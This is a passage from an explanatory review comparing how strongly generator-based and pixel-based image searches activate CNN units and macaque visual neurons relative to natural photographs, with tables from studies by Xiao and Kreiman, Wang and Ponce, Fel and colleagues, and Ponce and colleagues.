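Starting the search from a better point can test whether it had stopped early. For each unit in the four CaffeNet layers, Xiao and Kreiman took the 20 photographs that activated it most, the 20 in the middle of the ranking and the 20 that activated it least. They converted each set into codes and started the genetic algorithm from those codes.

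The researchers converted photographs into codes in two ways. Pixel matching adjusts a code until DeePSim's output looks like the photograph. Feature reading passes the photograph through CaffeNet and uses its fc6 values as the code, because DeePSim learned to rebuild pictures from those values. The table shows the average gain in final relative activation for each step up, from the worst photographs to the middle ones or from the middle ones to the best.

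| CaffeNet layer | Gain per step, pixel matching | Gain per step, feature reading |
|---|---|---|
| conv2 | 0.010 | 0.044 |
| conv4 | 0.037 | 0.113 |
| fc6 | 0.047 | 0.241 |
| fc8 | 0.056 | 0.353 |

The gains are statistically clear except in conv2, where they could easily be due to chance. Xiao and Kreiman describe the improvement as slight, which is fair for pixel matching. With feature reading, however, two steps in fc8 add up to about 0.7, close to the goldfish image's entire lead of 0.79 over the best photograph.

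Starting from the middle or worst photographs gave about the same result as starting from random codes, so the gain comes from the best photographs. The starting point doesn't change which images DeePSim can produce, which means the usual search had missed stronger images within the generator's range. The standard figures for late layers therefore understate how strongly DeePSim's images can activate a unit. Xiao and Kreiman acknowledged in 2019 that 10,000 images may not be enough to reach the maximum. They suggested that late units are more selective, which makes their best images harder to find.

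Restarting from different random codes would not have revealed that the search had stopped below the maximum activation. Across ten random starts, the final activation typically varied by less than 10%. Even with a curve that had levelled off, this agreement is better evidence that random starts tend to get stuck at similar activations than that they reached the maximum.

### Better searches through the same generator

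Xiao and Kreiman also tried two alternatives to the genetic algorithm that estimate a gradient by testing pairs of codes on either side of the current one. Images from both alternatives activated units less strongly than the genetic algorithm's images in conv2 and conv4, but more strongly in fc6, fc8 and the output layer of Inception-ResNet-v2. Xiao and Kreiman still suggested that XDream's performance was locally near-optimal, because their results were stable overall.

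Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, found much more room for improvement. They searched DeePSim's codes for 70 AlexNet units, allowing 3,000 images per run, and compared the genetic algorithm from the monkey experiments with several versions of CMA-ES. They divided each run's highest activation by the highest that any run had reached for the same unit, so a score of 1 means the best image found by any method. The averages without noise were:

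| AlexNet layer | Genetic algorithm | CMA-ES | SphereCMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2 | 0.525 | 0.770 | 0.901 |
| conv4 | 0.378 | 0.723 | 0.859 |
| fc6 | 0.244 | 0.577 | 0.766 |
| fc8 | 0.308 | 0.733 | 0.865 |

Across the seven layers tested, CMA-ES averaged 196% of the genetic algorithm's score. Every image came from the same generator, so the difference is due entirely to the search algorithm. The genetic algorithm did worst in fc6, the layer where Xiao and Kreiman's generated images had their largest lead over photographs in CaffeNet. In conv2, it reached only about half of the best known activation, so the search in the earlier experiment may not have reached the maximum there, even though conv2 was insensitive to the starting point.

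These shortfalls don't apply exactly to Xiao and Kreiman's results, because their runs were more than three times as long. Activation in the goldfish search was still rising at 3,000 images, so a longer run would presumably have reduced the shortfall, though how much is unclear.

Wang and Ponce designed SphereCMA to keep every code at the same distance from zero. Moving a DeePSim code farther from zero mainly raises the contrast of its image, and they chose a distance that gives high contrast from the start, because units usually respond more to high-contrast images. Some of SphereCMA's advantage may therefore come from contrast, and a higher score in the table doesn't guarantee that an image shows the unit's preferences more completely. Wang and Ponce later compared DeePSim with BigGAN using CMA-ES, with step sizes they had tuned on CNN units.

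### What simulated noise changed

Real neurons give different responses to the same image, so Xiao and Kreiman repeated the experiment with artificial noise. They treated a unit's activation as an average spike count and drew each observed count from a Poisson distribution, a standard model of random firing. A good image, defined as the expected best of 2,500 random photographs, produced about 20 spikes, the same number as a neuron firing 100 times a second for 200 milliseconds.

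A Poisson count with an average of 20 has a standard deviation of about 4.5. If one image produces 20 spikes on average and another 22, and each is shown once, the weaker image will get the higher count about 35% of the time, and the genetic algorithm will then favour the wrong parent.

Xiao and Kreiman tested five layers with this noise. The search still beat random photographs in four of them, but its advantage in CaffeNet's fc8 was no longer significant (p = 0.19). The generated images clearly exceeded the best photograph in ImageNet only in conv4 and fc6, whereas they had done so in all five layers without noise. When they reduced the count for a good image to 5 spikes, about half of the units in every layer they tested except fc8 still yielded super stimuli.

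Noise also changed which algorithm was best. The two gradient-estimating methods lost their lead in the later layers, and the simpler one often failed to find good images. In Wang and Ponce's comparison, heavy noise reduced CMA-ES's advantage from 96% to 46%.

Simulated noise makes the best images harder to find, but it does not change the generator or the unit's underlying preference. If a generated image fails to activate a unit more than photographs do in a noisy recording, the same kind of unit may therefore still yield a clear super stimulus without noise.

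### Newer networks

Xiao and Kreiman tested CNNs that date from 2012 to 2017, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated their layer-by-layer comparison on later designs. The figures above may not hold for vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and combine information across the whole picture from the early layers.

In the nearest follow-up, *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), Tausani, Muratore and colleagues used XDream for a different purpose. They first used it to generate an image that strongly activated each of 77 output units of ResNet-50, in both a standard version and one trained to resist adversarial examples. They then searched DeePSim's codes for images that differed from the first as much as possible while activating the unit about as strongly. A run stopped early if at least 90% of its current images activated the unit as strongly as, or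 more strongly than, the best of about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.

In the standard network, the share of runs that reached the photographic maximum depended on where Tausani and colleagues measured the difference between images. It was about 94% with a late layer, 67% with a middle layer and 13% with raw pixels. The runs that fell short averaged between 0.77 and 0.96 of the best photograph's activation. These searches had two goals at once, so the figures are conservative estimates of what DeePSim could achieve if activation were the only goal.

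The published averages for the adversarially trained network allow an estimate of the original XDream images' relative activation. The altered images that differed most in pixels kept about 66% of the originals' activation. If runs that stopped early are counted as exactly equal to the best photograph, the altered images averaged about 0.90 on the photographic scale. That puts the originals at about 0.90/0.66, or 1.4. This estimate is rough because it combines two separate averages, but it falls in the same range as the goldfish and honeycomb units.

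Tausani and colleagues also noticed that their images for the standard network lacked the fine repeating patterns that usually appear in pixel-optimized images for that network. DeePSim seems to suppress these patterns, so they probably don't explain why the images produced higher activations than photographs. Even so, 25 people did poorly at identifying the object category in the XDream images made for the standard network. They did about as well with images made for the adversarially trained network as with photographs.

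## Search with gradients in CNN units

XDream's raw-pixel search did badly on late units because 10,000 activations were too few to guide it. With gradients, a pixel search can compute a useful change to every pixel at once, so it reaches high activations quickly. Researchers can then measure how much activation a unit loses when the image must look realistic.

Few papers have made matched measurements of this loss. Most judge their images by appearance, a classifier's confidence or closeness to photographs. Many of their pixel-search baselines also include random shifts, blurring or penalties, which can themselves reduce activation. The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from a vision transformer, not a CNN.

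### High confidence from unrecognizable images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used gradient ascent on pixels to raise the softmax probabilities of AlexNet's output units. Each search started from the mean of the ImageNet photographs plus a little noise and continued until the probability reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting "fooling images" were unrecognizable. A penalty on large pixel values made them more recognizable and slightly lowered the network's confidence.

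A probability of 99.99% doesn't require an exceptional activation. A category reaches it once its raw score exceeds the combined score of the other 999 by $\ln 9{,}999$, or about 9.2. If the others together count as much as one category with a raw score of 15, as in the earlier goldfish example, a score of 24.2 is enough. The best goldfish photograph reached 40.55 in CaffeNet. A fooling image may therefore receive a near-perfect probability and still activate the unit less than a good photograph.

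The same researchers also evolved fooling images without gradients. When their algorithm changed pixel values independently, the median confidence across the 1,000 categories was 21.59% after 20,000 generations. When it evolved small networks that draw a picture from pixel coordinates, which favours symmetry and repetition, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to the figure for photographs. Many of these pictures were still unrecognizable. Restricting the search to certain kinds of images can therefore raise the score by making the search easier, even if the images do not look natural.

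Some of the evolved pictures contain features of their category, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Many repeat one pattern, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence a little. A generator that usually draws one object can't easily repeat a feature like this, so its image may activate the unit less strongly even though it shows the feature correctly.

Other parts of these pictures seem to exploit one particular network. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tested pairs of ImageNet networks with the same design and training but different random starting weights. The second network gave the same label as the first to about 64% of the pictures evolved using the first. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, the labels matched for only about 19% of pictures. Even when two networks of the same design agreed, the one that had guided the evolution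 was more confident in about 97% of cases.

### How DGN-AM searches a generator's codes

DGN-AM (deep generator network activation maximization) is the method with which Nguyen and colleagues introduced generator searches for CNN units. They used it mainly on CaffeNet's output units, reading the raw scores before the softmax. With DeePSim as the generator $G$, the search looks for the code

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_{z} \left[ f(G(z)) - 0.005\,\|z\| \right],$$

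where $\|z\|$ is the length of the code: the square root of the sum of its squared values. The search proceeds as follows:

1. DeePSim turns a random starting code into an image.
2. The target network processes the image and outputs the unit's activation.
3. The computer calculates the gradient of the activation back through the target network to the pixels, and then through DeePSim to the 4,096 code values.
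4. The search moves the code in the direction that raises the activation, while the penalty pulls it slightly towards zero.
5. The search clips each code value to between 0 and three standard deviations, using the spread of that value across codes of real photographs.
6. The cycle repeats for a set number of iterations.

The generator suppresses static in the third step. The gradient at the pixels may contain a fine pattern that would raise the activation, but that pattern has no effect on the code's gradient if no small change to the code can produce it. The lower limit in the fifth step is 0 because fc6 outputs zero for every negative input. The upper limit keeps each value within a range that photographs commonly produce. Nguyen and colleagues found that clipping greatly improved the images.

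They set the penalty weight, number of iterations and step size by random search, keeping the combination that gave the best-looking images. They also chose the generator by eye, from four that worked from CaffeNet's conv3, conv5, fc6 and fc7 features. The fc6 generator gave the best pictures, while the conv3 and conv5 generators tended to repeat fragments across the image. Xiao and Kreiman later found that generators working from conv4 and higher layers mostly reached similar activations, so a generator's ability to draw a coherent scene may be a poor predictor of how strongly its images can activate a unit.

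Nguyen and colleagues remark that they found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its image was. They give no figures, and it's unclear whether they compared different units or different search settings. If they compared units, there could still be a trade-off between activation and recognizability within each unit. For example, one unit's activation might be 60 for a recognizable image and another's 40 for an unrecognizable one, even if both units would respond more strongly to a less realistic image.

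A reviewer for NIPS 2016, which accepted the paper, objected to the remark because, if recognizability is unrelated to activation, a more recognizable image isn't obviously a better explanation of the unit. The reviewer suspected that earlier methods with weaker constraints produced higher activations, and noted that the reply had not answered this question. The paper's supplement gives activations for photographs and generated images in eight output categories, but the accompanying discussion covers only how similar the pictures look.

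The reviewer also pointed to an auditory neuron in grasshoppers that prefers sounds that do not occur in the animal's natural environment. The strongest stimulus for such a neuron may reveal little about its everyday role. This objection applies equally to free pixels and to generators, because it concerns relying on any single strongest image.

### Why DGN-AM's images may not be the strongest available

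The penalty, the clipping and the choice of settings can each hold the activation below the most that DeePSim allows, but not equally. The penalty in the formula costs little. Suppose that another code $z'$ activates the unit more than the best penalized code $\hat{z}$. Because $\hat{z}$ has the higher penalized score,

$$f(G(z')) - f(G(\hat{z})) \;\le\; 0.005\,(\|z'\| - \|\hat{z}\|).$$

If $z'$ is 200 longer than $\hat{z}$, the activation it produces in the unit can be at most 1 higher. For comparison, the goldfish image that Xiao and Kreiman found scored 72.42.

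A follow-up paper, *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016), describes the penalty differently. It writes DGN-AM's update as shrinking the code by a fixed fraction at each step. This corresponds to penalizing the square of the code's length, which can be a much larger penalty when codes are long. The penalty on long codes matters because, as Wang and Ponce observed, moving a DeePSim code away from zero mainly increases contrast, which usually raises activation.

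The inequality doesn't account for the clipping, which may exclude strong codes. The number of iterations also creates a search gap. According to the follow-up paper, the original settings used few iterations and a shrinking step size.

DGN-AM's pictures also looked worse for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 than for CaffeNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that DeePSim works better for networks similar to the one it was trained on, or that gradients propagate less well through deeper networks. The first explanation implies a range gap and the second a search gap, but we can't tell them apart from the pictures' appearance alone.

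### Adding a learned preference for realistic codes

*Plug & Play Generative Networks* treats these methods as variants of a single rule for changing the image $x$ at each step. In simplified notation, the change is

$$\Delta x = a\,\nabla \log p(x) + b\,\nabla \log p(c \mid x) + \text{noise},$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient over the pixels, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. The first term moves the image towards more probable images, where $p(x)$ is its probability among natural images. The second raises the classifier's probability for category $c$. The random noise makes the search explore. With $a = 0$ and no noise, the rule is an ordinary free-pixel search. DGN-AM applies the same rule to codes, and its only preference among them is for short ones.

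Nguyen and colleagues learned a better preference by making the generator part of an autoencoder, a system that compresses data and then rebuilds it. The generator turns a code into an image, and AlexNet computes a new code from that image. If the generator can't accurately render an unusual code, the new code tends to differ from the old one and to lie closer to the codes of real images. The difference between the two codes therefore estimates the direction towards realism.

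Their best version gave this direction a weight of only $10^{-5}$, against 1 for the category, and used almost no noise, but the direction still changed the results noticeably. DGN-AM's images of a category closely resembled the nine training photographs that activated the unit most, often with the same composition. The new method's images were more varied and looked more like random photographs of the category. If their activations are also like those of random photographs, they activate the unit less than the natural exemplar does, but the published comparisons use class probabilities and measures of image quality and variety, not raw activations.

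The objective is another reason to expect moderate activations. In the gradient of $\log s_c$, where $s_c$ is the softmax probability of the target category, the gradient of the category's raw score $l_c$ is multiplied by $1 - s_c$. At a probability of 0.97, the level the researchers required when they selected pictures to display, the gradient of the raw score therefore has only 3% of the weight it has when a method maximizes the raw score directly.

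The method also works on hidden units. For a conv5 unit in AlexNet that earlier work had identified as a face detector, it produced images of human faces, dog faces and houses whose windows resemble eyes. A search for the single strongest image would probably have shown only one of these.

### MACO and the cost of realism

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) avoids a learned generator's influence on the image by using a much simpler restriction. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude, which sets its strength, and a phase, which sets its position. The paper's method, MACO, fixes each wave's magnitude at its average across ImageNet photographs and searches only the phases. The search can move edges and shapes, but it can't put more energy into fine patterns than a typical photograph has.

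MACO also feeds the network a randomly cropped and slightly noisy version of the image at each step. The crop covers a quarter of the image on average, so the image has to activate the unit even when only part of it is visible.

Fel and colleagues removed these parts one after another and measured the effect on output units of FlexiViT, a vision transformer. They compared MACO with the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization*, which searches magnitudes as well as phases and normally uses ten kinds of random transformation. Without those transformations, the Fourier method is close to a free-pixel search because any image can be described as a sum of waves, though it adjusts broad patterns more readily than fine ones. Both distances in the table are lower when the optimized images are closer to photographs of the same category. The Fréchet inception distance compares whole sets of images,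 while the plausibility distance measures how far an individual image is from the photographs in the network's internal representation.

| Search on FlexiViT | Raw score | Fréchet inception distance | Plausibility distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO with crops and noise | 5.05 | 208.1 | 617.9 |
| MACO with noise only | 8.18 | 299.2 | 680.1 |
| MACO with neither | 11.7 | 324.5 | 707.3 |
| Fourier with transformations | 3.22 | 259.0 | 673.3 |
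| Fourier without transformations | 12.4 | 312.5 | 735.9 |

Fel and colleagues describe an inherent trade-off between raw score and realism. Most of this trade-off comes from the random transformations. Fixing the magnitudes alone lowers the score by about 6%, from 12.4 to 11.7, and hardly improves realism, because one distance gets better and the other gets worse. Adding crops and noise lowers the score by another 57% and brings the images much closer to photographs. For the Fourier method, the transformations lower the score by 74%.

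Some of that loss may have little to do with realism. If a search optimizes small crops enlarged to fill the network's input, the features may be too small in the complete image to activate the unit fully. Realism and activation can also improve together. With its usual transformations, MACO has a higher activation score than the Fourier method, and its images are closer to photographs. This comparison is with another regularized search, not with free pixels.

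The paper's wider benchmark covers 500 output categories in two vision transformers (FlexiViT and one other) and a CNN, ResNetV2. Its direct pixel search uses the same ten transformations as the Fourier method, so it isn't an unconstrained baseline. The benchmark reports realism and transfer to other networks, but not activations. Six other classifiers assigned 82% to 97% of the MACO images made with ResNetV2 to the intended category, compared with 20% to 64% of the Fourier images, which suggests that MACO's images rely less on quirks of the network used to make them.

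Fel and colleagues left learned generators out of the benchmark because such generators make images resemble photographs almost by design. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives the same reason. The exclusion is fair for a comparison of realism, but it means the benchmark can't measure how much using a generator reduces activation. No later study seems to have reported activations for an unpenalized pixel search, MACO and a learned generator on the same CNN units.

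In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) match a network's responses to reference photographs instead of maximizing activation. They start from references such as random pictures of a category or image patches that strongly activate a hidden unit, then adjust pixels until the values in several network layers have nearly the same distribution as they do for the references. This discourages repeating a pattern dozens of times, which would produce too many high values. For hidden units, they also weight each value by its contribution to the unit's activation, which helps exclude backgrounds that merely accompany the preferred feature. Because the target is the range of values in photographs, there is no reason to expect the result to be a super stimulus.

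### Diffusion models and matched activations

Gradient searches can reach much lower activations with a more realistic generator, as Wang and Ponce found with BigGAN. Diffusion models can make realistic images of a much wider range of subjects than BigGAN can, and researchers have tried several ways of searching them.

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text prompts. The method adds no new noise during generation, so the starting noise and the numbers that represent the prompt fully determine the image. The computer can then calculate the gradient of a unit's activation through every generation step. The search adjusts the starting noise and, separately for each step, the prompt's numbers, which gives it far more freedom than choosing words would.

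Augustin and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to produce images that maximized or minimized the same unit's activation. One ResNet-50 unit contributed to the score for fiddler crabs, and the images linked it to sand. A realistic texture that appears in both the high and low images is more likely to come from Stable Diffusion than from the unit's preference.

Zhou and colleagues published the most recent table that reports both activation and realism. At each step of a diffusion model, their method, EnergyDPS, estimates the finished picture, calculates how to change it to raise the activation, and adjusts the unfinished picture accordingly. They tested it on 100 features of a convolutional version of DINOv3, a recent vision model. Each feature is a pattern of activity across many units that a separate network had learned to pick out. They compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer,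 which searches for a text prompt.

| Method | Mean activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 |

QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality, and higher scores are better. EnergyDPS scored best on both, with almost the same activation as MACO. Four people also rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, MACO 1.92 and DiffExplainer 1.95.

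These activations don't show which method could activate the features most, because Zhou and colleagues deliberately tuned each method to about the level of the four best ImageNet photographs. They also included no free-pixel search. The table does show that images with similar activations can differ considerably in realism. At a level that photographs already reach, an image can be more realistic without activating the features less. Greater realism may reduce activation only in searches for activations above that level.

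Similar activations don't guarantee similar content either. In another test, Zhou and colleagues guided the diffusion model with both a feature's activation and a score for how well the picture matched a fixed text. Across four pictures, the activation stayed between 16.07 and 17.74 while the text score rose from about 4 to 41, and the subject of the pictures changed markedly. The text objective had therefore determined much of what they showed.

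## Generated images against photographs in monkey neurons

In monkeys, researchers have to search without gradients, using thousands of images at most and noisy scores. The main evidence that generated images can activate IT neurons more strongly than photographs comes from Ponce and colleagues' experiments in macaques. Their comparison is harder to interpret than the CNN one because of the noise and the small photograph collections.

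### The 46 evolutions in IT

Ponce and colleagues recorded from IT in six monkeys. Five had permanently implanted electrode arrays, and for the sixth the researchers inserted a probe on each recording day. The monkey kept its gaze on a small spot while images a little under 3 cm wide appeared on a screen 53 cm away. Each image lasted 100 milliseconds, with 100 to 200 milliseconds of blank screen before the next. An image's score was the firing rate between 70 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared, minus the background rate, measured over the first 60 milliseconds.

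Each generation contained 40 DeePSim images. The researchers mixed in 40 presentations of reference images, which included faces, body parts, places and simple line drawings. The first generated images were grey textures. Because the genetic algorithm kept the ten best codes unchanged, each later generation added only 30 new images. A full run of 250 generations took up to three hours and showed generated images 10,000 times, but only about 7,500 of them were different.

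To measure progress, Ponce and colleagues fitted a curve to the average response in each generation $g$:

$$r(g) = c + a\left(1 - e^{-g/\tau}\right).$$

Here $c$ is the starting response, $a$ is the eventual change, and $\tau$ sets how many generations the change takes. Responses to generated images changed reliably in 45 of the 46 experiments, and the average rise ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second across animals. Responses to the reference images stayed level or fell slightly in most experiments, so a general drift in the recordings can't explain the rise.

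The researchers then compared the highest response to any generated image with the highest response to any reference image. The two differed significantly in 25 of the 46 experiments, and the response to the generated image was higher in 24 of those 25.

An early account covering 35 experiments, by Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, in *Evolving super stimuli for real neurons using deep generative networks*, gives the maxima for each monkey in spikes per second:

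| Monkey | Generated | Reference | Ratio | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ri | 279.0 | 236.6 | 1.18 | 9 of 15 |
| Gu | 122.4 | 121.4 | 1.01 | 0 of 4 |
| Ge | 157.0 | 169.9 | 0.92 | 3 of 6 |
| B3 | 213.1 | 169.9 | 1.25 | 3 of 4 |
| Y1 | 156.4 | 146.3 | 1.07 | 1 of 6 |

These ratios are well below the 1.4 and 1.79 that the same kind of search achieved for the honeycomb and goldfish units, even though the neuron experiments compared the generated images with far fewer photographs. The researchers had also subtracted the background rate from the neurons' responses, and adding it back would bring every ratio closer to 1.

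### How noise inflates a maximum

The highest of many noisy responses tends to overstate how strongly the image activates the neuron, and the error grows with the number of responses. If a neuron responded equally to every image, apart from normally distributed noise, its highest response in 10,000 presentations would average 3.85 standard deviations above its mean, and its highest in 100 would average 2.51. With 10,000 presentations of generated images and 100 of photographs, the highest response to generated images would therefore be 1.34 standard deviations greater on average, even though the neuron has no preference.

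Ponce and colleagues avoided the simplest form of this error by showing reference images as often as generated ones, so in a full run each kind had 10,000 chances to produce a high response by chance alone.

A subtler form of the problem remains because the strong generated images together are shown more often than the best photograph. The reference sets contained either 108 or 2,550 pictures, so in a full run each picture appeared about 93 times or about four times. The search fills its later generations with strong images. If the best photograph and these late images would activate the neuron equally without noise, the photograph still has at most about 100 chances of a high response from noise, while the late images together have thousands. The late images can therefore again falsely appear stronger, by up to about 1.3 standard deviations.

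For a neuron firing at 100 spikes per second, the 130-millisecond window contains 13 spikes on average. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, their standard deviation is 3.6 spikes, or 28 spikes per second, and the false lead could reach about 37 spikes per second, compared with 43 for the largest average lead in the table. The actual bias is probably smaller, because the early generations were weak and several photographs may be nearly as good as the best one, but it could still account for some of the 24 wins.

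The significance test doesn't remove this bias. Ponce and colleagues pooled all the responses, repeatedly drew two random sets from the pool, and counted how often their maxima differed by as much as the real ones. A low p-value shows that the responses to the two kinds of image have different distributions. That could happen because the generated images evoked strong responses more often, even if none evoked a stronger response than the best photograph.

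The rise across generations is much more reliable evidence. It rests on the average response to all 40 images, and each image carried over from the previous generation was shown and scored again. A lucky score could therefore keep a code in the search without, by itself, raising the next generation's average.

### Retesting Ri-10 and Ge-7

Showing the images again gives a better check, and Ponce and colleagues did this for Ri-10, a single neuron in PIT. During its evolution, the response to generated images rose by 51.5 spikes per second while the response to reference images fell by 15.5. The final images showed a brown object topped by a smaller, round, pink or brown region with several dark spots. Two more evolutions on other days produced similar but not identical images.

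Two days after the first evolution, the researchers tested Ri-10 with 2,550 natural images and the top generated image from each of 210 generations. They showed each image 10 to 12 times and averaged the responses. Generated images from late generations gave the highest firing rates. Five of the ten most effective natural images showed the head and torso of a monkey, which fits the evolved image, which had a spotted pink region above a brown body.

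The early account by Ponce and colleagues lists a comparison for monkey Ri that appears to be this retest. The best generated image reached 130.3 spikes per second and the best photograph 104.2, a relative activation of 1.25. The same monkey's maxima from single presentations averaged 279.0 for generated images and 236.6 for photographs. Those averages include other sites, so noise doesn't explain the whole gap between them and the retest values, but the gap suggests how far a single lucky response can exceed an image's usual effect.

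The retest answers the objection about noise for this neuron. Averaging about 11 showings reduces the random variation to less than a third, and the retest excludes lucky scores from the evolution. Any remaining bias favours the photographs, because there were 12 times as many of them as generated images. With pure noise, the expected maximum is about 3.5 standard deviations for the 2,550 averaged responses to photographs and 2.8 for the 210 to generated images.

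The retest also reduces the effect of familiarity, because all the images appeared about equally often. In an evolution, the reference pictures repeat while the generated ones keep changing, and neurons often respond less to a picture that has been shown many times.

The result was different at site Ge-7, which the researchers tested against the 2,550 natural images, also two days after its evolution. The images that activated it most were photographs of an animal-care worker who visited the monkeys every day in a protective mask and gown. They beat the best generated image by an average of four spikes per second, or 3.7% of the site's maximum rate. In the early account, the figures for monkey Ge that seem to belong to this test are 87.0 for the best photograph and 83.5 for the best generated image, with standard errors of 3.8 and 4.4. The two were nearly tied, and the generated image might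 well have come first without the photographs of this worker.

Ge-7's evolved images looked somewhat like the masked worker, so the small shortfall is poor evidence that they missed what the site responds to. The generator may have been unable to make a stronger image (a range gap), or the search may have failed to find one (a search gap). There is some evidence for a search gap. Wang (2023), in *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds*, ran the genetic algorithm and CMA-ES on the same neurons, alternating their images, and CMA-ES reached higher firing rates. The 2019 experiments used the genetic algorithm, so DeePSim could probably have produced images that activated many of those sites more strongly.

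### What a larger photograph collection might change

CaffeNet's goldfish unit gives a rough idea of how much difference a collection much larger than 2,550 images could make. The unit's highest activation rises by about 4.6 with each tenfold increase in collection size. If that trend also holds for smaller collections, the best of 2,550 random photographs would reach about 28. The best photograph in all of ImageNet reached 1.45 times that.

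Ri-10 responded only 1.25 times as strongly to its generated image as to the best photograph tested. If the neuron's best photographic response grew in the same proportion as the goldfish unit's, about 90,000 random photographs would be enough to match the generated image. The analogy is loose, because the researchers' set included many monkeys and faces, which suited Ri-10 better than random photographs would have, and because a neuron's firing rate is limited. Even so, a 25% lead over a few thousand photographs can't establish that the generated image would outperform natural images in general.

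Ponce and colleagues partly overcame the limit by using AlexNet to find promising photographs. After about ten evolutions in three monkeys, they searched a collection of about 60,000 or 100,300 photographs for the ten whose fc6 features were most like those of the evolved image. They tested these photographs at the same site in the same session. The evolved images evoked an average of 59.4, 38.5 and 38.3 spikes per second in the three monkeys, compared with 30.8, 26.3 and 21.4 for the matching photographs.

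That is a large difference, and averages don't have the bias that maxima do. But the best of the ten photographs may have done much better than their average. Similarity in AlexNet's fc6 layer is also an imperfect guide to what activates an IT neuron, so the most effective photograph in the collection could have been one that ranked low.

Selecting images with a model fitted to the neuron itself should work better. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* ranks about 200,000 rendered images for each V4 neuron by predicted response, far more images than a monkey could view repeatedly. The reliability of this ranking depends on how accurately the model predicts the neuron's responses.

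### Success rates from V1 to IT

Rose and colleagues ran about 250 evolutions in two monkeys, using DeePSim with CMA-ES. They recorded near the border between V1 and V2 (the next visual area), in V4 and in IT. For each site, they chose reference images that had already produced strong responses there. The table shows how often the final generated images evoked a significantly higher average response than the reference images.

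| Area | Monkey A | Monkey B | Both monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1/V2 | 96.6% of 29 | 88.6% of 35 | 92% |
| V4 | 78.6% of 28 | 66.7% of 30 | 72% |
| IT | 61.4% of 70 | 55.0% of 60 | 58% |

Comparing average responses avoids the inflation of single maxima, but it is an easier test for the generated images, because the best reference image activates a neuron more strongly than the average one does. In 54 of the 130 IT experiments, the generated images failed even this test.

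Many of those failures may have occurred because the search itself failed. In 30 of the IT experiments, the final images didn't reliably evoke stronger responses than the first generation either, so little or no optimization had taken place. Failed searches were more likely because Rose and colleagues tested every site at least once, whether or not it responded well to images, and scored each image on a single presentation.

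Searches in IT were also slower, taking a median of 17.5 and 16.4 generations in the two monkeys to reach half their maximum gain, compared with 10.5 and 12.0 in V1/V2. Units in later AlexNet layers also needed more generations than those in earlier layers. A session of fixed length may therefore leave a larger search gap in IT than in V1.

The reference images may also have been harder to beat in IT. The photographs that worked best there mostly showed monkeys, people and other mammals, and a site that responds to a whole face may respond less when DeePSim produces only fragments of one. The success rates don't show how much of the shortfall comes from this limit on what DeePSim can produce and how much comes from the search missing the best images within its range.

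### Why a generated image might win

Ponce and colleagues suggest that their images may lie further along a tuning axis than anything the animal normally sees. A tuning axis is a property, such as eye size in a face, along which a neuron's response steadily changes. Earlier recordings had shown that IT neurons often respond more to a distorted picture than to the original. If the suggestion is right, a super stimulus exaggerates a property that already drives the neuron in photographs.

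The experiments are consistent with this idea but did not test it directly. A model fitted to one neuron's responses to photographs underestimated that neuron's responses to evolved images, so the extra firing may come from features that varied little among the photographs.

Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, mapped how neurons' responses change around evolved images and found smooth, bell-shaped peaks. These peaks suggest that a neuron prefers a particular combination of features and responds less when any of them goes too far. If responses kept rising, a search would stop only at the limit of what the generator can produce. The peak could still lie beyond the range of photographs, so the evolved image could be exaggerated.

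The shape of the curve is also less decisive than it looks. Wang fitted these maps with the Kent function, which describes a bell-shaped surface on a sphere. When every code has the same length, even a unit that computes a simple weighted sum of the code values has a peak. Its response at an angle $\theta$ from the preferred code is

$$f(\theta) = f(0)\cos\theta,$$

which falls to half at 60 degrees. Only a narrower peak would count against a steady slope.

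A generated image may also activate a neuron more strongly than a photograph because it contains less. Rose and colleagues measured complexity as the share of an image's wave components needed to rebuild it. The median was about 0.16 for their evolved images and 0.49 for ImageNet photographs. Images from shuffled versions of the evolved codes had a median of about 0.22, so the generator's tendency to produce simple images doesn't fully explain the evolved images' low complexity. Adding objects inside a neuron's receptive field (the part of the view to which it responds) can lower its firing rate. An evolved image could therefore produce a stronger response than a photograph by showing the preferred feature at ordinary strength with less around it to suppress the response. Cutting the feature out of a photograph and showing it on a plain background would test this.

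Position and size could contribute too. In Ponce and colleagues' evolved images, the distinctive shape usually formed on the side of the picture that the recorded hemisphere processes. In a photograph, the features are wherever the photographer placed them. When the researchers moved, resized and rotated a few images, the order of the neurons' responses to the photographs changed less than the order of their responses to the evolved images. The evolved images may activate neurons strongly partly because they closely fit one position and scale, and adjusting a photograph in the same way might close part of the gap.

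Contrast is a less interesting but serious possibility. Wang found that even when the scores are pure noise, the norm of DeePSim codes increases during a CMA-ES search, which raises the images' contrast. Late images from such a search therefore tend to have high contrast regardless of what the neuron prefers. Photographs don't go through this search, so a fair comparison would have to match the contrast of the two sets of images.

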